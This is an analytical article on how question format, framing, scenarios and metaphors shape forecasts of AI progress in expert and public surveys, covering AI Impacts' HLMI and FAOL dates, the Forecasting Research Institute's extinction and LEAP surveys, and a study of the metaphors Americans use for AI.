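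The gap also appears for individual occupations. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could fully take over the job of retail salesperson by 2043 was 50%. Among those who gave the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

A gap of 17 years is larger than the change that drew attention to the survey, a 13-year shift toward the present in the combined date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. Both surveys used both formats, so the format does not explain that change. Grace and colleagues also tested the change among fixed-probabilities respondents alone and found it significant (*p* = .0001). Even the later of the two 2023 results, 34 years, was closer than the combined 2022 result, 37 years.

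### Why the formats might disagree

People who refused to answer are unlikely to be the cause. Grace reports that, on average, 96% of the respondents who saw one of the survey's ordinary questions answered it.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who must supply a probability anchor on even odds, but this explains only part of the pattern. It could explain why researchers asked for a probability gave 50% for HLMI within 40 years, when the answers of those asked for a year imply about 77%. But a pull towards 50% should also raise the probabilities for the near future, and these were too low as well. A researcher who answers 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance should give roughly 23% for 10 years. The median answer was 10%, which is further from even odds.

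People may start from the present, when the event has not happened, and adjust too little. If asked for a year, they would start at zero years from now and stop too soon, which gives an early date, while if asked for a probability they would start at zero per cent and stop too low, which implies a late date. This matches the direction of the gap for all three years in the HLMI question, but it is only a conjecture, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits data one has already seen. A survey could test it by asking some respondents about a very distant year first and then about earlier ones, so that they start from a high probability.

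The fixed-probabilities format also assumes that the event will eventually become 90% likely. A person who thinks there is a 20% chance that machines will never do everything has no truthful answer to the 90% question. Some respondents apparently dealt with this by typing enormous numbers. The mean answer for when FAOL would be 10% likely was about 508,000 years. Such answers barely affect the median, which is the same whether the latest dates are 500 or 5 million years away. The 50% question is a problem only for people who think the event will probably never happen.

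### From individual answers to a single date

Since half of the researchers named years and half named probabilities, AI Impacts can combine them only by turning each person's answers into a full curve. It uses gamma curves, which start at zero and level off at 100%. The probability that the event has happened within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = [1/Γ(*k*)] ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*,

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it over more or fewer years, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes it end at 100%. Each respondent has given three pairs of a year *t*ᵢ and a probability *p*ᵢ. A computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that make the squared misses, Σ(*p*ᵢ − *F*(*t*ᵢ))², as small as possible. The analysts then take the mean of all the curves and publish the year in which it reaches 50%, as Zhang and Dafoe did for the American public.

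A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through all three of a respondent's answers. Adamczewski found that the fitted curve often matched two answers and missed the third. Where one researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined result hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were good enough.

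The method of averaging makes more difference. If three researchers give 5%, 10% and 90% for the same year, their mean is 35% and their median is 10%. With real answers, Adamczewski found that the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it. The effect is strongest for FAOL, where by 2100 one large group of curves is close to zero and another is close to 100%. The group near zero holds down the mean, so the mean curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

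Averaging the years people give for each probability is useless when a few answers are in the millions. Adamczewski chose the median, largely because it gives the same result whether one takes it over years or over probabilities. He rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low".

Adamczewski advises against reducing the results to a single year. In his summary of the combined curve, the median researcher sees a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that machines can do all tasks or all occupations. The same curve reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years later than AI Impacts' date for HLMI. The difference comes mostly from his decision to pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, rather than from his averaging method. He notes that his method and the original one give very similar 50% dates for each milestone taken separately.

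He defends pooling on practical grounds, arguing that readers will remember one headline result whatever the researchers do, and will pick the one they like if the survey gives two. Of 20 academic works that cited the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the earlier date is reported more often. AI Impacts had conceded the problem a year before in its announcement of the previous results, *2022 ai expert survey results*, which described the headline forecast as "biasedly not including" the answers about FAOL.

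Whether to pool the dates for the two milestones depends on why they differ. If researchers have one event in mind and the wording pushes them to different dates, averaging may cancel some of that effect. If they have two different events in mind, the average, 2073, is a forecast of neither. The same doubt applies to the question formats, which AI Impacts does pool. The well-known date of 2047 for HLMI is a compromise between 2040 and 2057, and a survey that used only one format would have published one of those dates. Adamczewski also points out that some of the apparent disagreement among experts arises because they answered different versions of the question, so one could describe expert opinion on the date as unstable rather than divided.

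### Every task or every occupation

The choice between HLMI and FAOL changes the estimated date much more than the choice between years and probabilities. In 2023 the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, 69 years later. The two are close in meaning, since Grace and colleagues applied the same test to every task for HLMI and to every occupation for FAOL. Both questions were about feasibility, and the instructions for both were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

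In all four surveys, researchers placed FAOL more than half a century after HLMI. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
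| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for 2024 come from the newest survey, which AI Impacts carried out that December and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the survey's dates and describes its method. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which the invitations came. The answers were well over a year old when they were published.

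Portfolio says that the 2042 date comes from asking respondents to estimate the year in which the probability of HLMI would reach 50%, which is a fixed-probabilities question. But Grace writes that the surveys have used almost identical questions each time and kept all the different framings, so about half of these researchers probably never named a year. News reports and academic papers easily lose this detail, and readers then assume that experts stated the date outright.

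The wording even affects the trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI came one year closer and the date for FAOL moved 28 years further away. Someone who followed only HLMI would have concluded that opinion had stood still. (The dates for FAOL are less certain, since fewer people answered that question and their answers varied more. In 2023, 774 researchers answered it, and 1,714 answered the one about HLMI.)

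Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they discuss several differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A respondent who fears a world war could therefore reasonably give a later date for FAOL. But this can't account for much of the gap. By 2047, the estimated chance of HLMI reaches 50%, while the chance of FAOL is roughly 17%. If disruption were the whole explanation, and if it always prevented automation, researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption before 2047 at about 65%, which is more pessimistic than most people are.

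The order of the questions may matter more. Before they forecast FAOL, respondents estimated when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be fully automated, and estimated a date for that too. Someone who has just given 2120 for psychotherapists can hardly give 2060 for all occupations. Respondents who received the HLMI question weren't asked about specific occupations first, and when they read "every task" they may have thought of tasks that AI already does or nearly does.

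The word "occupation" does not seem to lead people to give later dates by itself. In the fixed-years format, the median chance within 20 years was 50% for retail salespeople, 30% for every task and 2% for every occupation. Taken literally, "every task" includes every task of a salesperson, a surgeon and a novelist, so its median should have been close to 2%. Many respondents probably read it loosely, as most tasks or typical tasks, but looked for exceptions when they saw the list of occupations.

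Respondents may also have understood the two terms differently. A nurse's job could seem to be more than a list of tasks, since it includes responsibility for a patient and the judgment to decide what to do next. On that reading, machines might manage each task separately and still fail at the job. The definition of HLMI leaves little room for this reading, because deciding what to do next is also a task, but people answering a long survey don't examine definitions that closely.

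Another set of answers from 2023 is much closer to the HLMI forecast than to the FAOL one. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years would need another 20 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because the projection assumes constant speed and covers one area of AI at a time, while machines could do everything only once the slowest area reached human level.

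An experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would ask some respondents about FAOL without the preceding questions about occupations, and others about HLMI after having them name the hardest task they could think of. Half of each group would also get the instruction about disruption. If the gap disappeared once the lead-in questions were the same, question order would explain it. If the gap remained, that would suggest people do distinguish between tasks and occupations.

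### Do laypeople show the same effect?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from AI researchers, who work with numbers every day. Members of the public might show a larger gap between the two formats because they have thought less about the subject, or no gap because they answer both with round guesses.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study. In May 2024, it asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive and feel from its own point of view. The answers are not forecasts of transformative AI, because subjective experience and the ability to do every job could each exist without the other. But each person was asked for either a year or a probability, and the public and the researchers received the same questions.

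| Group | Median year for 10%, 50% and 90% | Median probability in 2024, by 2034 and by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| US public | 2030, 2050 and 2075 | 5%, 30% and 60% |
| AI researchers | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 25% and 70% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the years in which the curves reached 50%. They found no significant difference between the formats (*p* = .882). They did not report a separate test for the public, so a difference among laypeople could have gone undetected in the combined sample.

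The choice of years also makes this a weak test. In the fixed-years format, the public's median probability passes 50% somewhere between 2034 and 2100. The other format's answer, 2050, falls within that range, but the raw answers would also have agreed if the true gap had been 30 years. Respondents gave no probabilities for the years in between, so the result depends on the shape of the fitted curves there. The HLMI question included 20 and 40 years, so its result depended much less on the curves.

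At the upper end, answers do differ between the formats. Among members of the public, the median estimate was a 90% chance by 2075 when people named a year, but a 60% chance by 2100 when they named a probability. AI researchers gave a 90% chance by 2100 when naming a year and 70% when naming a probability. In both groups the fixed-years format again produced more cautious estimates, although there is no significance test for this comparison.

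Dreksler and colleagues suggest that the answers disagree at the upper end because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". In a separate question, half of the public gave a chance of at least 25% that AI would never have subjective experience. These people think the chance that AI will ever have it is at most 75%, so no year they name for the 90% question could match their view. They had to name one anyway, and many seem to have picked a year that sounded distant enough. The disagreement may therefore reflect a missing answer option more than a difference in how people think about years and probabilities.

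The median years given for a 10% and a 50% chance were 2030 and 2050 in both groups, which suggests that many people, including experts, choose round years. Rounding could hide a small difference between the groups, since someone whose estimate is slightly later than 2050 may still write 2050.

In 2018, the American public expected high-level machine intelligence decades before experts did. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents answered a fixed-years question, the format that leads AI researchers to give later dates. If laypeople react the same way, the format can't explain why the public's date was earlier, and a fixed-probabilities question might have produced an even earlier one.

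### How to find out which format is more accurate

None of these surveys can show which format gives the better forecast, because the predicted events have not happened yet. A later date is not necessarily more realistic. If machines can do every task by 2040, the fixed-years format will have made researchers look too cautious.

Forecasts that come due sooner could help show which format is more accurate. The 2023 survey also used both formats to ask about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or building a website that processes payments. Respondents expected most of the tasks to be feasible within ten years. Once it is clear which tasks AI can do by a given date, researchers can read each group's probability for that date from the curves and compare it with what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event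 happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one format gives 60% for a task and the other gives 35%. Their scores are 0.16 and 0.42 if AI can do the task by then, and 0.36 and 0.12 if it can't.

The thirty-nine tasks, however, provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they depend on the same technology. If AI advances quickly, the format that gives earlier dates will be more accurate on nearly all of them, while slow progress over the decade would favor the other format. A fair comparison would need forecasts from many unrelated fields, made in both formats and in different years. It is also hard to judge whether an AI task has become feasible, because the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if none has tried.

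A simpler experiment would show which answer people prefer on reflection, though not which is right. The respondents typed numbers into boxes and, as Adamczewski notes, never saw the curves that analysts later drew from them. Researchers could show each person the curve, explain what it implies in the other format, and let them change their answers. The woman who said 20 years would learn that she had also given only a 30% chance for that date, and would have to decide which answer she believed.

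## How far do examples and scenarios inside a question move the answer?

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked survey questions that list familiar events for comparison, and others that describe several possible futures and ask people to choose between them. In one survey, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million after researchers added comparison events and changed how people wrote their answers. A critic of another survey argued that its descriptions of future AI may have pushed experts towards expecting fast progress.

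The extinction survey collected estimates of the probability of a disaster by 2100. The expert survey collected predictions of how other experts would describe the state of AI at the end of 2030. Neither survey collected estimates of an arrival date.

### The survey on human extinction

The extinction survey accompanied a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) introduces the tournament's two groups, superforecasters and experts on dangers to humanity. Bridget Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. She adds that the public survey's respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. The 912 respondents were probably more comfortable with percentages than the average adult.

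Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the survey in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The institute recruited members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and first asked them for percentages. It then went back to the same people with ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time it asked them to fill in the X in "1-in-X".

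| Group and answer format | Median chance of human extinction by 2100 | Median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1-in-X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The new median for extinction from any cause was one-fiftieth of the lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

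The share of the danger that people attributed to AI hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half when they answered in the 1-in-X format. So people may have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but very little idea of how large any of them is.

The factor of 750,000 compares two medians, so it does not mean that each person divided their first answer by 750,000. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 always answer close to zero, 45 always answer 5% or more, and ten switch from 5% to almost zero. The median falls from 5% to almost zero, even though 90 people have not changed their answers. We would need each person's two answers to know how many people changed theirs, and by how much.

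The public's percentages lay between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first thought that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of the specialists. But the second survey makes this agreement less impressive, because people who want to say "unlikely, but worth worrying about" may choose a number between 1% and 10% whatever they know about the subject.

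He gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she called herself an optimist and put it at perhaps 15%, though an estimate that 15% of flights crash would not be considered optimistic.

### Answer scale or comparison events?

The institute replaced percentages with the 1-in-X scale and added the list of events at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the fall in the median. The same people answered both times, so a difference between samples can't explain the fall. There was no control group that answered twice in the same format, but it is hard to believe that second thoughts alone would lower the median so far.

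The scale could matter because people pick numbers that sound right. We mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where they tend to lie between 5% and 95%, and we see "1 in X" in lotteries. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely may type 1% on one scale and 1 in 10 million on the other, and feel that the two answers mean the same thing. Tiny probabilities are also awkward to type as percentages. Someone who already believed the chance was 1 in 15 million would have had to type 0.0000067%.

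The events might act as anchors that lower people's answers, like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. Or they might teach people what small probabilities mean. Someone who learns that lightning kills one person in 300,000 may realise that 5% was a far bigger claim than they intended, and it would be unfair to call their second answer inconsistent with the first.

In a follow-up that Karger describes to Rodriguez and Harris, the institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several people then chose the lowest number left. This is evidence of anchoring, because removing events should not have changed people's answers if the events only taught them how to use small numbers. Karger points out that these people may also have been trying to say "as unlikely as possible" with the options they had. He gives no figures, so we don't know how common this was or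 what happened to the median.

There is some evidence outside the subject of extinction that question format matters even without comparison events. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 general-knowledge questions and judged how likely they were to be right. Some gave a probability, while others estimated how many answers they would get right out of 100 questions on which they felt equally certain. The second group tended to give lower judgments and claimed complete certainty less often. But these were judgments about quiz answers on a scale from 0 to 100, so they give no reason to expect a fall by a factor of several hundred thousand.

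Comparison events can also raise an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When she heard the figure for lightning, she reasoned that allergies probably kill more people than lightning does, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. Karger's figure was about 1 in 50,000. Her new estimate was above the lightning figure, so she had reasoned from the comparison and not just moved towards its number. This is only one person, and Karger says he doesn't know whether such comparisons help on average.

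Four randomly assigned groups would separate the two changes:

| | No comparison events | With comparison events |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | First survey | Untested |
| **1-in-X** | Untested | Second survey |

The untested group with percentages would read that the chance of dying from lightning is about 0.0003%. If its answers stayed near 5%, the scale would have caused most of the fall, whereas a drop to a tiny fraction of a per cent would point to the events used as examples. Readers who debated the result online proposed a version of this experiment and a 1-in-X version with common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). They disagreed about what it would show.

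### Is the lower number better?

An answer of 1 in 15 million looks too low, though nobody can check either answer against the facts. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years. At that rate, a species has about a 78 in a million chance, or 1 in 13,000, of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, so their natural risk is presumably smaller. But 1 in 15 million would make them more than a thousand times safer than the typical species, and that figure also has to cover nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. The comparison events may have moved people from an answer that was too high to one that was too low.

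Karger expects comparison events to improve forecasts of rare events on the whole, because most people have little practice with numbers such as 1 in 10,000. He proposes testing this on questions with known answers, such as deaths from lightning, and then moving gradually to harder ones. One could ask how likely a random person is to die from lightning 50 years from now, when today's statistics will still be relevant but less reliable. The last step, to an event that has never happened, would still require a large extrapolation.

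These results do not carry over directly to AI timelines. If only very powerful AI could kill everyone, then

P(extinction through AI by 2100) = P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(it causes extinction by 2100, if it arrives).

The comparison events could have changed either factor, or both. A separate project by the institute, also described in the interview, shows that the dates may have little to do with estimates of the risk. It brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger from AI. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Yet they gave almost the same probability that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (88% and 90%).

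Comparison events probably have a much smaller effect on forecasts of AI's arrival, since people usually put the chance of human-level AI within a few decades between 10% and 90%. A statistic about lightning is little help to someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of it by 2050. The events might matter more for very early dates, such as next year. These are guesses, since nobody seems to have run the experiment with a question about when AI will arrive.

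### How the institute's staff explained the gap

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cited the factor of 750,000 as proof that the way a question is worded or presented can enormously bias answers. One of the institute's researchers disagreed, attributing the extinction result to the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities rather than to framing, which the researcher said is mainly about how a question is phrased.

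Some evidence supports this. People seem to handle small probabilities badly in general. Preston and Baratta found in 1948 that people treated small chances as larger than they were. The institute has also begun a larger experiment on such forecasts, led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger said in 2024 that some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others, but he did not know whether this would hold up because only a few hundred people's forecasts had been collected by then.

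However, format also affects estimates of ordinary probabilities, as the AI researchers' forecasts of HLMI showed. Their probabilities for the same date differed by less than a factor of two between formats, so the institute's researcher is probably right that tiny probabilities explain why the extinction effect was so large, but they don't explain why format matters at all. Either way, a reader who sees only the 5% will be misled about how firmly the public holds that view.

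Another employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought that the tournament's participants were probably less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had well-considered views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible. The superforecasters' median for AI was 0.38%, so at least half of them gave estimates well below 1%. When the institute later scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 short-term questions, both superforecasters and experts did substantially better than the educated public.

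But none of this tests whether they would resist a change of format, and as of September 2024 the institute had not tried the 1-in-X question on either group. Professional knowledge gave little protection in Preston and Baratta's study, where university teachers of mathematics, statistics and psychology, most of them professors, showed the same distortion as students. The parallel is loose, because participants responded to stated probabilities rather than estimating unknown ones.

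Superforecasters could be less affected than the public and still be strongly affected. If the new format reduced their 0.38% estimate for AI by a factor of only 1,000, it would become about 1 in 260,000. That reduction is much smaller than the public's factor of 600,000, but it would be enough to change almost any policy argument that relies on the number.

### Three futures for 2030

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks experts about AI progress. A question in its 2025 report, which superforecasters and members of the public also answered, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. This question is closer to AI timelines than the one on extinction because it concerns what AI will be able to do by a certain date. Respondents were to judge what AI could do at reasonable cost and as reliably as a professional, not whether anyone would adopt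 it.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Household robots make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from humans. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.

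The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. Bouchard raised objections about the content of the scenarios, the meaning of "best matching" and the use of predicted votes as probabilities.

### Did the slow scenario set the floor too high?

Bouchard argues that the slow scenario already contains a great deal of progress, so people who read it as the lower end of the range will expect too much. Its label may add to this by suggesting that anyone who expects less is being extreme. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge a future more likely when they can picture it easily. If so, several paragraphs about AI that books holidays and writes songs could also make that future seem more likely than stagnation, which the question never describes.

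Bouchard argues that the scenario is ambitious by citing the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. But the robots in the slow scenario are slower than people and need a consistent environment, so they could well arrive before the robot in that forecast. Bouchard also describes the scenario as nearly, or even fully, human-level AI, which goes too far because the scenario leaves so much research and creative work to people. The software part of the scenario has looked less remote since METR's result of May 2026.

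The researcher who replied to Bouchard defended the question on several grounds. People who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose "slow", the researcher argued, because the question asked for the "best matching" scenario and the instructions told them to pick the one that fitted their views overall. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey and led to less careful answers. Other questions in the survey, including the one based on the Technological Richter Scale, cover a wider range of outcomes. Some respondents held the opposite view to Bouchard's and thought that the slow scenario had already happened.

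This shows that the answer options logically cover everyone's view, but not that the scenarios had no influence on people's expectations. Someone who firmly believes in stagnation will choose "slow" either way, but someone without a firm belief may take the three descriptions as a hint about what well-informed people consider possible. Another problem is that some respondents thought the slow future had already arrived, so they and Bouchard could give the same answer and mean different things by it. The institute had tested a version with a section on current capabilities, but such additions make the survey longer.

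The objection is reasonable, but it is only a suspicion. An experiment could test it by giving half of the respondents a fourth scenario, "stagnation", in which AI hardly improves after 2025. If the descriptions had no influence, the shares for "stagnation" and "slow" in this group should add up to the share for "slow" in the other group. If they added up to much more, the original question would have made people expect too much progress.

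### What "best matching" leaves out

The second objection is that the institute, in its announcement, presented the answers as the chance that the rapid scenario itself would happen, including the prize-worthy novels and cures for cancer. The question was only which scenario would be "best matching the general level of AI progress".

The chance that an outcome is closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one differs from the chance that everything in the rapid scenario happens. If the moderate scenario is at 50 on a scale of progress and the rapid one is at 90, any outcome above 70 is closer to the rapid scenario, including an outcome of 72 in which AI has cured nothing. A person might give a 23% chance to a result above 70 and only 5% to a result of 90 or more. Reporting the 23% as the chance of everything in the description would make this person seem much more confident than they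 are. The institute quickly accepted this objection and promised to add the missing qualification.

### Predicted votes and probabilities

The third objection is that respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, rather than giving the probability of rapid progress. The pseudonymous writer titotal shows why the two numbers can differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

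Let *p* be a person's probability of rapid progress. Let *a* be the percentage of the panel that they think would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and *b* the percentage that would choose it otherwise. The share they should expect on average is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Two experts with different beliefs can then arrive at the same prediction:

Expert A, who thinks rapid progress 10% likely: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%.

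Expert B, who thinks it 25% likely: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%.

B thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely as A does, but their survey answers are identical. The predicted share of the panel choosing "rapid" is guaranteed to equal the probability of rapid progress only if everyone on the panel would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and nobody would choose it otherwise.

The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. The institute uses squared error, so the best prediction is the average expected share, and both experts should answer 23%. If it used the absolute difference between prediction and result, the best prediction would be the median share. Since both experts think rapid progress is less likely than not, A should then answer 15% and B 4%.

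Bouchard gives the example of someone who thinks an Icelandic volcano has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 and is asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted. Bouchard's answer is 100%, because an eruption is slightly more likely than not and the volcanologists would all agree about it. But under squared scoring the best answer is 51%, the person's own probability, which roughly halves the expected error compared with 100%. So the method can work when everyone will agree about the outcome and respondents understand the scoring. Neither condition is likely to hold for a panel that already disagrees about whether the slow scenario has come true.

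It is also unclear which question people thought they were answering. The scenarios and instructions filled three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. According to titotal, one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The report itself was inconsistent about the question. Its main text gave a probability of rapid progress, a footnote described the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", and the questionnaire asked for the percentage who would choose it. We can't tell whether most respondents simply wrote down how likely they thought rapid progress was. If they did, the original report may have described their beliefs quite well.

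### The correction and what remains untested

By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed its report and its online announcement. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. This describes the question correctly, but the experts' probabilities are still unknown because they never gave them.

The institute still defends its reasons for asking this way. Experts may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how many of them chose that description, so the institute can score the predictions and reward accuracy. Karger adds that separating a person's own view from their prediction of the panel's view is useful, because someone who would call any amount of progress "rapid" can still predict fairly well what others will say. He also told titotal that the error had no large effect on the report's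 main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that a problem with one of the report's 18 questions does not invalidate the rest.

Karger and his colleagues have evidence that asking people to predict others' answers can improve accuracy. In an experiment he describes to Rodriguez and Harris, they split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and asked them forecasting questions that would soon be resolved. The first group gave its own forecasts with no reward for accuracy, the second was paid for accuracy, and the third predicted what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

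This supports the general idea, but not the wording of the scenario question. In the experiment, people predicted forecasts that superforecasters had made before the outcome was known. Panelists instead predict how people will vote once the outcome is known, and that vote can be nearly unanimous about something that seemed unlikely beforehand. titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario and adding one or two questions about the panel for the institute to score later. This would have made the survey slightly longer but avoided most of the confusion.

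In the November 2025 discussion, the researcher who defended the question said that the panel includes tests of framing and that the institute would share more about them. No comparison of two versions of the scenario question seems to have appeared since. The scenarios may therefore have made the 23% higher or lower than what experts actually expect, by an unknown amount.

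## Do metaphors and humanlike language for AI change what people expect of it?

Someone who thinks of AI as a growing child may expect more of it in 20 years than someone who thinks of it as a calculator. Both comparisons came up when researchers asked Americans to describe AI in their own words. Experiments that vary how AI is described have found small effects on trust and understanding, and sometimes none. Only one of these experiments asked for anything close to a forecast.

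### The metaphors people choose for themselves

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like". About 1,000 people answered each month from May 2023 to August 2024, except in four months when technical problems interrupted the survey. After removing unusable answers, including 276 that closely resembled ChatGPT's, the researchers had about 11,800 metaphors. Software grouped answers with similar meanings into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged into 20 that covered about nine in ten answers.

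| Trend over the period | Metaphors and their share of answers |
|---|---|
| Rising | Assistant (8%), robot (8%), child (4%), teacher (3%), friend (2%), god (1%) |
| Falling | Search engine (9%), computer (7%), synthesiser (3%) |
| No clear trend | Tool (10%), brain (10%), future shaper (5%), genie (4%), lifeform (2%), animal (2%), unexplored realm (2%), folklore character (1%), thief (0.5%) |
| Reported inconsistently | Library (5%), mirror (4%) |

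"Synthesiser" covers comparisons with painters or cooks who combine materials into something new. "Future shaper" covers comparisons with forces that change society, such as the spread of smartphones. The paper's table shows a rise for mirrors, but its text describes a fall.

The researchers also measured how humanlike each metaphor was. A language model estimated how likely the words "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it":

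*A* = log{[*P*(he) + *P*(she)] / *P*(it)}.

A metaphor counts as humanlike if *A* is above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts, because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% in relative terms over the period, so a share of 20% would have become about 27%.

A second automatic method compared each answer with lists of words that people associate with warmth or competence. The metaphors' warmth scores rose by 41%, and their competence scores fell by 8%. These scores are rough. For example, one answer that scored as warm compared AI to a gentle, loving dog that might suddenly bite.

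Some of the metaphors suggest how AI will develop. Children grow up and lifeforms spread, for example, while a hammer doesn't change. Gentner's theory of analogy holds that people carry over relations from the familiar thing to the new one. If so, people who chose "child" might expect human-level AI sooner than those who chose "tool". None of the 20 groups centres on catastrophe, unlike comparisons with nuclear war or Pandora's box. The survey measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, not when people expected AI to reach any given level, so it can't confirm this guess.

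### Why a metaphor may follow from a belief

People's metaphors helped predict how much they trusted AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date of the survey and use of AI tools together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for humanlikeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

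People may choose metaphors that fit what they already feel about AI, so these correlations don't show that a metaphor changes what anyone believes. A writer who suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her novels may call AI a thief because she already distrusts it. A student who got good advice from a chatbot may, because of that advice, both trust it more and call it a teacher.

Statistical adjustment only partly solves this problem, because the researchers adjusted for how many AI tools people had used but not for whether their jobs were at risk or whether AI had helped them. Respondents also gave their metaphor before they rated their trust, so someone who had just written "thief" may have given a lower rating to be consistent. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that their data do not allow causal conclusions.

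The changes over time have the same weakness. People may have begun to call AI a friend or an assistant because more of them had talked to chatbots that behave like one, in which case the product changed the metaphor. Or journalists and companies may have spread the new comparisons, which then influenced how people saw the product.

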